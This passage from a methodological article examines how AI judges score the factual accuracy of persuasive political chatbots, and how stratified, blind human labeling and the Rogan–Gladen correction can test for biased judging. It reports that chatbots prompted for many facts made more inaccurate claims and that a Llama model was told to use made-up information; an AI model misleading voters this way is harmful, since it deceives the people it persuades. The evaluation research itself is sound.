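The article test also seems to have used a different judge. Lin and colleagues say that Sonar Pro rated the articles and Sonar Huge 128k-online scored the American messages. Both are Perplexity models with web search, so they may make similar errors, but the correlation of 0.79 doesn't directly apply to the judge whose scores produced the 22.5-point gap. If Sonar Pro scored the later Canadian and Polish messages, the test is more relevant to those.

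The fact-checkers also rated more than accuracy. They answered seven questions about each article, including whether it was unbiased and whether it was objective. A judge that lowers its scores for one-sided writing would therefore agree well with them. This is a serious problem for persuasive messages, which are one-sided by design.

Even with perfect reference ratings, a judge could correlate highly with fact-checkers and still be biased against one side. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.82 with the fact-checkers' ratings. If the judge then took 14 points off every right-leaning article, and those articles made up half the sample and were as accurate as the rest, the correlation would drop only to 0.79. A bias more than twice as large as the standard Polish gap could therefore go unnoticed in the article test.

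The test with laypeople used the right kind of text, and probably the right judge, but the question was wrong because participants saw the judge's score and explanation before giving an opinion. Someone who doesn't know whether Harris still supported Medicare for All in 2024 will probably accept an evaluation that refers to "multiple sources". In the earlier study, the crowd rated the articles directly, so its success doesn't show that people can spot errors in a finished evaluation.

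Agreement with an evaluation also doesn't show what score a person would have given. A reader might think a message deserves 50 points, see a score of 25 with a sensible criticism, and choose "somewhat agree". If readers did this for all the pro-Trump messages, they would agree with every evaluation even though the judge's scores were 25 points too low.

Averaging over the two parties can also hide disagreement between them. The crowd's average rating was about 4.4, the same as if Democrats had averaged 5.2 and Republicans 3.5. Such a disagreement would be most informative for the pro-Trump messages, where a harsh judge would distort the results most.

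A better test would have hidden the judge's verdict and asked people to score the 80 messages themselves. Subtracting their average score from the judge's, separately for Harris and Trump, would then have estimated the judge's signed error for each candidate. The estimates would have been rough, with only about 40 messages per candidate, but they would have measured the errors that matter for the comparison.

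### Inaccurate or just one-sided?

Lin and colleagues published 16 sample evaluations, eight for each candidate. The samples suggest that the judge often took points off for one-sidedness as well as for false statements.

A pro-Trump message about school choice, for example, got 20 points out of 100. It included a story about a Las Vegas mother whose son had used a voucher to attend a private school. The judge criticized the message for being one-sided and for leaving out the argument that vouchers take money from public schools, but didn't call the story false. Another message, which credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with economic growth, got 25 points, partly because it didn't mention that growth had already begun under Obama. A third said that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare. The judge called this accurate but gave it only 75 points because the message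 left out his earlier openness to cuts.

The Harris chatbot also lost points for one-sidedness. The judge gave 0 to a message that praised her transparency, although it wrote that the message's factual accuracy was difficult to assess. The judge's objections to the other three low-scoring Harris messages were more specific. One message said that she supported Medicare for All, a position the judge found she had dropped. In the four low-scoring pro-Trump examples, the judge mostly objected that the messages left out criticism, gave Trump disputed credit for the economy, or contrasted with his past record.

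Seven of the eight pro-Trump evaluations comment on bias, subjectivity, balance or missing context, compared with three of the eight pro-Harris ones. Lin and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the counts don't measure how common such comments were among the 8,134 scored messages. But the examples show how the judge could produce differential error without getting any facts wrong. If it notices missing context more often in pro-Trump messages, it will score them lower even when the facts on both sides are equally accurate.

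The judge also treated opinions inconsistently. It gave 100 points to a message that praised Harris's "consistent commitment to integrity, honesty, and ethical behavior", which is not much easier to check than her transparency. It gave 95 points to a detailed pro-Trump explanation of a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, despite calling it biased, possibly because the message contained many correct figures. The school choice message contained almost nothing the judge could confirm.

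Researchers can reasonably count a misleading omission as an inaccuracy, as professional fact-checkers often do. But they should disclose this rule in the study, and human raters should apply it to both sides. Otherwise, readers will think a score of 20 means most of the message was false.

In the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee raised this issue, asking whether a claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively would be a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check. The researchers added more sample evaluations and replied that the claims about personal qualities rest on factual claims that are inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such".

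The referee accepted the revision, but the researchers conceded a lot in their reply. If a claim is inaccurate only under one interpretation, the accuracy score depends on which interpretation the judge applies, and that could differ between candidates. In response to another referee, the researchers also labeled the accuracy analyses "post hoc", meaning not registered in advance, and therefore less certain than their main results.

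The same question arises in the experiments where researchers instructed the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. One of the published Canadian examples compares the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. Such a message contains very little to fact-check, yet the average score without facts was about 76 in Canada, compared with 81 under the standard instructions. In Poland, the scores were 77.6 and 78.5. A measure of factual accuracy should probably exclude most of these messages instead of giving them scores close to those of messages full of evidence.

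In Canada, preventing the chatbot from citing facts also tripled the gap between the candidates. Perhaps the chatbot made more sweeping and less defensible statements about Poilievre when it could not cite evidence. But we would also expect a larger gap if the judge evaluated how well a flattering description fits a candidate. The Polish gap didn't grow when the chatbot avoided facts, so the explanation may be more specific to Canada.

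### How much error would erase each gap

If the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots were equally accurate, the judge's average signed errors for the two would have to differ by the entire measured gap. In the United States, the judge could, for example, have scored pro-Trump messages 22.5 points too low on average, or scored them 11 points too low and pro-Harris messages 11.5 points too high.

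To see how demanding this is, suppose that the judge takes 50 points off a message when it considers it one-sided, and that this is its only error. The last column shows how many more messages per 100 it would have to penalize on the right than on the left to create the whole gap:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Extra messages penalized per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first replies from 12 other models | 48.7 | 97 |
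| United States, conversations | 22.5 | 45 |
| Poland, standard instructions | 6.3 | 13 |
| Canada, average of both instructions | 4.7 | 9 |
| Canada, standard instructions | 2.2 | 4 |

In the United States, errors this unequal are possible but unlikely. In the wording experiments described earlier, judgmental words lowered scores by about 11 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and hedging lowered them by 17 with GPT-4o. Even if either effect applied to every pro-Trump message and no pro-Harris message, it would be too small to make the errors this unequal. The chatbots on both sides also had the same style instructions, and the judge penalized one-sided praise of Harris too.

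The pro-Trump messages were therefore probably less accurate on average, at least if accuracy includes misleading omissions, but how much less is unclear. If the judge's signed errors for the two sides differed by 10 points, which would be in line with those wording effects, the true gap would be 12.5 points. The 48.7-point gap in the other models' first replies would be even harder to explain by judge error alone, but its size is just as uncertain because it comes from the same judge.

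The Polish gap is small enough that the judge could have created all of it. Somewhat more attention to missing context on one side would be enough to penalize 13 more messages per 100, even without a strong political bias. Lin and colleagues also don't describe testing the judge on Polish text, and in the study by Saju and colleagues, other models were right less often about Polish claims than about English ones. Weaker performance in Polish wouldn't create a gap by itself, because both chatbots argued in the same language, but it makes an American validation less relevant. The real gap could be about six points, somewhat larger, or zero.

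In Canada, the measured gap is very weak evidence about accuracy. The gap under the standard instructions is 2.2 points, which is smaller than the four-point change that Bakke and Heggelund produced by slanting the search for evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the combined gap, 3.7 to 5.8 points, excludes zero, but it accounts only for sampling error, so even the direction of the true difference remains uncertain.

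The gap had the same direction in all three countries, but a judge that relies on left-leaning sources, or is quicker to criticize right-leaning arguments, could produce this pattern. The agreement would be good evidence of a general pattern if the countries had used unrelated judges with independent errors. As it is, the Canadian and Polish results add little to the American one until people have scored some of the messages.

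Other researchers can't easily do this. Lin and colleagues published the scores and analysis code, but they share the conversations only on request, case by case, because someone could use them to train more persuasive chatbots. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the evidence most useful for testing the judge isn't public.

### When chatbots use more facts

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbot instructions instead of political sides. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions at random. The "information prompt" was an instruction to present many facts and much evidence. The others included instructions to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral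 values.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations. Then gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o with web search, scored each claim from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. Scoring individual claims is closer to ordinary fact-checking than scoring whole messages, because extraction should remove most of the opinions and metaphors.

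The information prompt was the most persuasive, but it lowered the share of accurate claims in some of the strongest models:

| Chatbot | Information prompt | Other prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% | 16 |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% | 14 |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% | 10 |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. So with the information prompt, a participant probably got about twice as many accurate claims, but also several times as many inaccurate ones.

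Accuracy was less stable across studies than the difference between prompts. Under the same information prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher in the third study than in the second, a change as large as GPT-4o's entire drop. But the prompt's effect had the same direction in both studies, and because of random assignment, differences in political issues can't explain it. The chatbots may still have brought up more obscure facts about those issues when instructed to provide more evidence.

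To validate the judge, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to evaluate 198 chatbot messages. The fact-checkers counted the claims in each message and scored each claim, as well as the message as a whole, from 0 to 100. Their average accuracy scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88), and their claim counts correlated with the judge's at 0.87.

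This is a better test than either of those by Lin and colleagues. The texts were real political messages from the experiments, and the fact-checkers gave their own scores instead of saying whether they agreed with the judge's. The test shows that the judge can usually tell a largely accurate message from a largely inaccurate one.

The validation doesn't show how accurate the judge was on the messages behind the drop from 78% to 62%. That drop occurred in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but all 198 messages in the validation sample came from the August 2024 version. The newer version was more persuasive, made many more claims when prompted for information, and had a measured accuracy about 12.5 points lower overall. If it used more precise figures or cited less familiar sources, the judge may have wrongly rejected more of its accurate claims. The sample also included no messages from GPT-4.5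 or Grok-3.

The correlation is also higher than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers sampled messages evenly across the judge's accuracy scores from 0 to 100, even though most claims in the experiments scored high. Even sampling helps find errors on inaccurate messages, which would otherwise be rare, but it also raises the correlation by making the messages more varied. Evenly spread scores have a standard deviation of about 29 points. If an ordinary sample had a standard deviation of 15, a judge with errors of the same size would have a correlation of about 0.63.

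A message's average score can also hide errors on individual claims. If the judge scores one claim 30 points too high and another 30 points too low, the average doesn't change, but either claim might end up on the wrong side of the cutoff at 50. Hackenburg and colleagues got substantively the same results using average scores instead of the cutoff, so the drop doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff. But both analyses use the same judge, so a tendency to score specific claims too low would affect both.

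Judge error could explain GPT-4o's whole drop only if the judge's signed errors differed by 16 points between the prompts. Suppose that 85% of the claims were accurate with either prompt and the judge's specificity was always 80%. Its sensitivity would then have to be 88% with the other prompts and 69% with the information prompt. In the invented bike-lane example, a sensitivity 15 points lower on specific claims created a gap of less than six points. So judge error could easily explain part of the drop, but it could explain all of it only if the judge did very badly on the extra facts.

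Accuracy probably did decline. A chatbot prompted to produce 25 facts in a short conversation is more likely to make claims it has little basis for. The judge and the chatbot were both versions of GPT-4o, so any errors they shared would probably lead the judge to accept more of the chatbot's false claims, which is unlikely to have created the drop. If the judge's error rates were the same with both prompts, the true drop would be larger than 16 points. For example, it would be about 23 points if the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

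In the study, GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, a much newer and larger model. This result would be worth checking by hand. GPT-3.5 may have kept to safer statements, or its claims may have been vaguer and so easier for the judge to confirm.

The researchers also told a large Llama model to use made-up information. The share of its claims rated inaccurate was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the normal information prompt. Either the model mostly ignored the instruction, or the judge accepted many of the made-up claims. If the judge accepted them, its specificity would be low on the kind of claim that a persuasive chatbot might invent.

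The 198 messages in the existing validation sample probably include some written with the information prompt and some written with other prompts, because all the experiments assigned prompts at random. Subtracting the fact-checkers' average score from the judge's in each group would give a first estimate of the two signed errors, at least for the older GPT-4o. To test the 16-point drop itself, fact-checkers would also have to score messages from the March 2025 version.

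## Designing a human-checked sample that tests the comparison

The main purpose of a validation sample in a comparison is to estimate how much the judge's signed error differs between conditions. Human raters therefore have to label claims from every condition in the study itself, and enough of them to make the estimate's margin of error smaller than the reported gap.

### Which claims to label

Researchers should draw claims at random within each condition and record each claim's chance of selection. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) requires random selection within each condition. A single draw from all the claims would select more from the condition that produced more. In the bike-lane example, two-thirds of the labels would go to claims from the information prompt.

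If researchers label whichever claims are convenient, they need strong assumptions to generalize from them. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with Alzheimer's disease in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*. Health records contain some wrong diagnoses, and the reliable ones came from autopsies, which only some patients had agreed to. They reweight the autopsied patients to resemble the rest, which works only if they have correctly modeled who agrees to an autopsy. They also assume that the records are equally reliable in the two groups they compare. Researchers studying differential error can't assume this, because it is what they are testing.

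When both chatbots answer the same prompts, researchers can draw prompts at random and label the claims in both answers. A prompt about an obscure subject may cause the judge to make more errors on both answers, and these errors partly cancel when one chatbot's score is subtracted from the other's. To use Arawjo's corrected tests on paired data, researchers need a human label for each selected item in every condition. Two chatbots rarely make exactly the same claims, so pairing probably helps most when the judge scores whole answers.

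Researchers also need to test the judge on different claims from the ones they used to improve it. If they reword the judge's prompt after reading some of its disagreements with the human checkers, the judge will make fewer errors on those claims than on the rest, and a sample that includes them will understate its error rate. Arawjo considers even such informal adjustments a form of cheating.

### Including more of the hard cases

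A random sample may contain few judge errors, especially false acceptances, because most claims are accurate. Researchers can find more errors by dividing each condition's claims into groups, called strata, and labeling more claims from the strata where they expect mistakes. The judge's verdict is a natural way to divide them, and topic is another. Each stratum then has to count according to its share of all the condition's claims:

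signed error = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the claims × average error in the stratum)

Here is how this works for the earlier example of two equally accurate chatbots, where the judge is stricter with B. Suppose raters label 140 claims that the judge accepted and 140 that it rejected from each chatbot, and find mistakes at exactly the expected rates:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
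| Share of all claims that the judge accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False acceptances among 140 accepted claims | 7 | 4 |
| False rejections among 140 rejected claims | 28 | 56 |
| Signed error in points, unweighted | −7.5 | −18.6 |
| Signed error in points, weighted | 0 | −10 |
| Sensitivity, unweighted | 83% | 71% |
| Sensitivity, weighted | 95% | 85% |

For B, the weighted signed error is 0.70 × 4/140 − 0.30 × 56/140 = −0.10, which is correct. The unweighted figures are wrong because rejected claims make up half of the sample but only 20% of A's claims and 30% of B's.

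Weighting each labeled claim by one over its chance of selection gives the same result. If chatbot B made 1,000 claims, the judge accepted 700 and the raters labeled 140 of those, so each labeled acceptance counts as five claims. Each labeled rejection counts as about two.

Too many strata can make the estimates worse. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) took data sets that people had fully labeled, revealed only some of the labels, and checked how closely different sampling methods recovered the full result. With a budget of 100 labels, dividing each of four task groups into five score ranges worked better than dividing it into ten, which created 40 strata and left 30 of them with only two labels each.

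As a simple default, Liu and colleagues recommend grouping the items by the judge's score and labeling the same proportion of each group. When a quarter of the items were labeled, sampling without these groups raised the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the full result) by 7–62% on data about which answers people prefer, and nearly tripled it for one question-answering system.

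### Hiding the verdict and the condition from raters

Raters who see a model's label tend to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who labeled themes in quotes from community conversations. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against reference labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and the same labels had an F1 of 0.79 when the reference labels came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Seeing the suggestions did not save the crowdworkers time.

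Experts also agree with a model more often when they see its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model's topic labels averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Showing raters the verdict only after they disagree with it creates a similar problem. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators re-examined the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time with access to its label and reasoning. Agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.97. It could not have fallen, because nobody re-examined the cases where the annotators and the judge had agreed, and the paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

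These tasks leave more room for interpretation than most fact-checking, so the effect may be smaller when a rater can look up an exact figure. But even a modest effect can hide differential error. If raters adopted the judge's verdict on half of its mistakes about chatbot B, the judge's signed error for B would appear to be −5 points instead of −10, while its signed error for A would still be zero. The human check would then miss half of the false gap between the chatbots.

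Raters shouldn't know which condition a claim comes from, since they may expect one chatbot or political side to be less truthful. Researchers can remove the chatbots' names and mix the claims in random order. This won't work completely for political messages, because the text often reveals the side.

### Crayton's check of a comparison between prompts

Crayton applied many of these ideas to one data set. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and the small Qwen3-8B, answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists, under six prompts. Some prompts pressured the model, for example by insisting that an invented film was real. An automatic scorer used fixed rules to decide whether each response contained an unsupported claim, and sent ambiguous responses to DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model.

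The reference labels also came from AI models, with Mistral Large 3 as the first rater and MiniMax M3 as the second. The study therefore measures how much the scorer disagrees with other AI models, and it would miss any mistakes the scorer shares with them.

The pooled F1 of 0.916 comes from a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 for each prompt. The table shows the false rejections for each prompt, which Crayton calls false positives because a "positive" there is an unsupported claim. It also shows precision, the share of flagged responses that really contained an unsupported claim, in this sample and in a separate sample of hard cases:

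| Prompt | False rejections | Rate (95% interval) | Precision, hard cases | Precision, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% (17–55%) | 68% | 79% |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% (0.5–14%) | 80% | 88% |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% (0.7–20%) | 67% | 96% |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% (3–24%) | 76% | 83% |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% (8–36%) | 63% | 80% |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% (0.9–24%) | 63% | 97% |

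With only 20 to 38 acceptable responses per prompt, the differences in false rejection rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The hard cases came from 550 responses, mostly ambiguous ones and answers to prompts that put pressure on the model. Crayton did not reweight them, so precision on them is weak evidence of precision on the whole data set. The choice of sample also reversed one comparison. The scorer flagged unsupported claims 23 points more often with the Authority prompt than with the Existence prompt in the balanced sample, but 19 points less often among the hard cases.

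A third sample tested the comparisons directly. Crayton took 300 combinations of model and question, collected the responses to four follow-up prompts for each, and calculated the difference between prompts once with the scorer's labels and once with Mistral's. The differences in how often the models made unsupported claims were:

| Comparison | Scorer | Mistral (95% interval) | Scorer minus Mistral (95% interval) |
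|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only − Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) |
| Confidence − Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) |
| Confidence − Existence with direct answer | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) |

In the first comparison, most of the apparent effect disappeared, and the rest could be due to chance. The effects in the other two kept their direction. All three comparisons used the same scorer, so whether it was good enough depended on the comparison. MiniMax's labels also gave 2.3 points for the first comparison, and its results for the other two were within four points of Mistral's. But changing seven of the 600 labels behind the first comparison would erase the remaining 2.3 points.

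Crayton also tried to correct the second comparison without using Mistral's labels for the 300 pairs. The correction used separate error rates for each prompt, estimated from the 48 responses in the balanced sample. It reduced the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. That interval is too wide for the correction to be useful here, mainly because the error rates came from so few responses.

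From this work, Crayton derives a protocol with seven steps:

1. Before looking at results, define an error, list the prompts, models and questions that the comparison covers, and decide how much judge bias is tolerable.
2. Draw a random or deliberately balanced sample from both conditions, and keep any collection of hard cases separate.
3. Hide the hypotheses and the automatic labels from the raters, and have two of them label some of the same cases independently.
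4. Report all four counts of right and wrong verdicts for each condition. If rules handle some cases and a model handles others, report these separately too.
5. On identical cases, calculate the difference between conditions with the judge's labels and with the reference labels.
6. Keep the finding only if the two prompts test the same thing, the sample measures errors in each condition and represents the cases in the study, and the result of step 5 is acceptable. Otherwise qualify, reject or withhold it.
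7. Validate again after any change to the prompts, judge, models, sampling or raters.

Step 5 is the most useful addition to common practice because it checks the number a study reports. Step 6 covers a problem that better labels can't solve. The Existence prompt allowed models to answer hypothetically, so a model that described an invented film may have been following instructions. Crayton therefore withheld a comparison between the Authority and Existence prompts, even though Mistral's labels showed a clear difference of 15 points.

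### How many labels are enough

The number of human labels needed depends on how much the judge's errors vary. The judge's error on a claim is its label minus the human label, which is +1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 for a correct verdict. For chatbot A, four claims in 100 get +1 and four get −1, so the average error is zero and the variance is 0.08. For chatbot B, two get +1 and twelve get −1, so the average is −0.10 and the variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13.

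The number of labels per condition for a given 95% margin of error on the difference is then:

n = (1.96 / margin)² × (variance for A + variance for B)

For a margin of three points, this is (1.96 / 0.03)² × 0.21, or about 900 claims from each chatbot. Stratifying by the judge's verdict lowers the number:

| Margin in points | Simple random sample | Same proportion of accepted and rejected claims | Best split between accepted and rejected claims |
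|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 320 | 250 | 210 |
| 3 | 900 | 690 | 570 |
| 1 | 8,070 | 6,200 | 5,150 |

At the pace of the students who checked claims for *HalluHard*, labeling 900 claims from each chatbot would take about 150 hours. A large company or a major study could fund that. But the resulting three-point margin of error is barely smaller than the 3.3-point gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, and reducing it to one point would take nine times as many labels.

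Estimating the accuracy gap from human labels alone would take about 1,370 claims per chatbot for a margin of three points. Adding the judge cuts the human labeling by about a third with a simple random sample and by more than half with the best split, provided the judge labels enough claims to make their sampling error negligible.

These numbers are correct only if the judge's errors on different claims are unrelated. Claims from the same answer often depend on the same source, so the judge may get several of them wrong together. If raters label ten claims per answer and the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.05, the number of labels needed rises from 900 to about 1,300. Labeling fewer claims per answer, from more answers, limits this increase. Pairing the two models' answers to each prompt can reduce the required sample. If the judge's errors on the two answers have a correlation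 of 0.3, about 640 pairs are enough.

The formula also works for scores from 0 to 100. Suppose the differences between the judge's scores and blind human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points for each candidate in the study by Lin and colleagues. Blind human scores for 40 messages per candidate would then give a margin of about nine points, which would have been enough to test the American gap of 22.5 points. Testing the Polish gap of 6.3 points with a margin of three points would take about 340 messages per candidate.

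Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false rejection rates, when the rates are around 20–30%, takes about 292 acceptable responses per prompt. If 80% of claims are accurate, raters would have to label about 365 claims per condition to find 292 accurate ones. Detecting the same difference in false acceptance rates would require 292 inaccurate claims, and therefore about 1,460 labels per condition.

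This sample needs 365 labels rather than 900 because it is used to answer an easier question. At 80% accuracy, a 10-point difference in false rejection rates distorts the measured gap by eight points. A sample that can usually detect a distortion that large may still miss a four- or five-point distortion, so a nonsignificant result would not show that a small gap is real.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and Arawjo's software does not correct for judge errors with fewer than 15. In the example with chatbots A and B, 30 labels per chatbot would give a margin of about 16 points. Thirty may be enough for the statistical tests to work, but not to rule out judge error as the explanation for a gap of typical size.

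These labels are necessary even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no verdicts, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. Yet about 37% of tests on the judge's raw labels found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

### Labeling in two stages

The best split of human labels between accepted and rejected claims depends on the judge's error rates, which researchers don't know in advance. In a two-stage design, they first label a small pilot sample and then put the remaining labels where the pilot suggests errors vary most. For chatbot B, more than half of the labels should go to the rejected claims, although these make up 30% of its claims.

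Medical researchers use this approach because checking records is expensive. Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* that one HIV clinic spends over $60,000 a year to check the records of about 4,000 patients. They worked out which records to check when error rates differ between the groups compared. Their method checks records in waves and updates the plan after each one. In simulations, it gave more precise results than standard designs. It also checks a minimum number of records in every stratum, such as ten, because the plan might otherwise leave some strata unchecked.

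With AI judges, sampling different types of items at different rates often saves only a modest share of human ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates the saving for two types of items. It is up to 12.9% when the judge predicts human ratings very well on one type and poorly on the other (squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the squared correlations are 0.6 and 0.3. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, likewise find that stratifying helps when the size or direction of the errors differs between strata.

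Researchers can skip a pilot by using the judge's own confidence to decide where to put the labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that can do this. However, the method can make estimates less accurate when the judge is confident but wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 19 question-answering systems, checking whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with labeling the same proportion of every stratum, its effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the method cut the labels in the judge's top stratum from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain that the answers there were supported, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported.

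This method reduced the error in the individual estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but with 100 labels per system it picked the wrong system as the best 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional sampling. Researchers comparing chatbots should therefore choose a design by how well it estimates the difference between them.

When a small pilot determines how many more labels each stratum gets, simply pooling the pilot with the later labels tends to understate the judge's errors. If the judge is wrong on 10% of a stratum, a pilot of ten claims will find no errors there about a third of the time. The plan may then assign few additional labels to that stratum, so the misleading pilot result will dominate the estimate. If the pilot instead finds too many errors, the plan will assign more labels, which will dilute the pilot's result.

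When Liu and colleagues used the pilot to determine the split and then pooled the labels, the estimates were biased by up to 1.8 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time. A compromise between the pilot's plan and one based on the judge's confidence gave smaller errors than the confidence-based plan for 17 of the 19 systems, but its intervals were still too narrow. With an unbiased method of combining the labels, the pilot-based plan was less accurate than proportional sampling for every system.

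A pilot can also make the judge look better than it is, which leads researchers to plan too few human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, 65 human ratings combined with a judge's ratings of 2,000 items are as informative as 200 human ratings alone, if the squared correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.7. If the squared correlation is actually 0.4, Kim's formula gives the equivalent of only about 106 human ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of the correlation.

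Lee and colleagues use a pilot to decide how many accurate and inaccurate claims to label. They start with about ten of each, then add more of the type that contributes most to the uncertainty. Under their formula, researchers would label one inaccurate claim for every two accurate ones from chatbot A, although only one in five of the chatbot's claims is inaccurate. Raters don't know which claims are inaccurate until they check them, so the obvious way to find more inaccurate ones is to sample more of the claims the judge rejected. As the table for chatbots A and B shows, sampling this way distorts the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless researchers reweight the sample.

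For most comparisons, labeling the same proportion of accepted and rejected claims in each condition is a safer start than a complicated two-stage plan. Crayton suggests a simpler two-stage approach, in which researchers first label paired cases to see whether the difference keeps its direction, then collect more labels for a correction only if the study needs one.

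## Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Human labels can do more than reveal a biased comparison. If researchers know how often the judge accepts accurate claims and rejects inaccurate ones, they can work backward from the share of claims it accepted to the share that is really accurate. The formula for measured accuracy was:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J, which is Se + Sp − 1, gives the true accuracy:

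θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. The invented judge that accepted 78 of 100 claims had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so the formula gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 80%, which is the model's true accuracy.

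### Separate or shared error rates

When error rates differ between two groups, each group needs its own sensitivity and specificity in the formula, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Here is what happens to chatbots A and B, which are equally accurate but face a judge that is stricter with B:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap in points |
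|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Share judged accurate | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own rates | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Corrected with shared rates | 86.7% | 73.3% | 13.3 |

With separate rates for each chatbot, the calculation is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 for A and (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75 for B. Both equal 0.80, so the false gap disappears. If a researcher instead pools equal numbers of labels from both chatbots, the shared rates are a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Correcting both scores with these rates makes the false gap a third larger than it was before correction.

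With shared rates, the specificity term cancels out of the comparison, so the correction only divides the measured gap by J. Shen and colleagues use the same division to compare two groups of patients. If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the division undoes the shrinkage the judge caused. But J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the division always enlarges the measured gap, whether or not the gap is real. In Schultzberg's example, where a true improvement of two points appears as a decline of 0.25, the correction would turn it into a decline of 0.29.

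Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact error that shared rates leave in one condition's corrected accuracy:

error = [θ(Se_own − Se_shared) + (1 − θ)(Sp_shared − Sp_own)] / J_shared

For chatbot A this is (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05) / 0.75, or +6.7 points, and for B it is −6.7.

They also tested shared rates on partly simulated data about four AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). The judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and its error rates depended on the kind of attempt. The shared correction used the exact average rates from the validation data, so its only flaw was sharing them. Even so, it left the worst-affected agent's success rate off by 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of the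 250 repetitions.

Researchers who reuse one validation set for every chatbot therefore assume that the error they most need to check for is absent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a shared correction can be further from the truth than the raw scores, and recommends first checking whether J is the same for both models. Fiedler calls this check necessary but not sufficient. Chatbots A and B are an example of why it is not sufficient, since they have the same J.

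### What else the correction assumes

The validation sample doesn't need to have the same share of accurate claims as the study, because sensitivity and specificity are measured separately on accurate and inaccurate claims. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set that was 50% accurate and validation sets that were 25–75% accurate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but the three other methods they tested for using the human labels did not.

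Researchers can add inaccurate claims to a validation sample to measure specificity better, but those claims have to be as hard to catch as the ones the chatbots make. If researchers create them by changing dates in true sentences, they will learn only how well the judge catches wrong dates.

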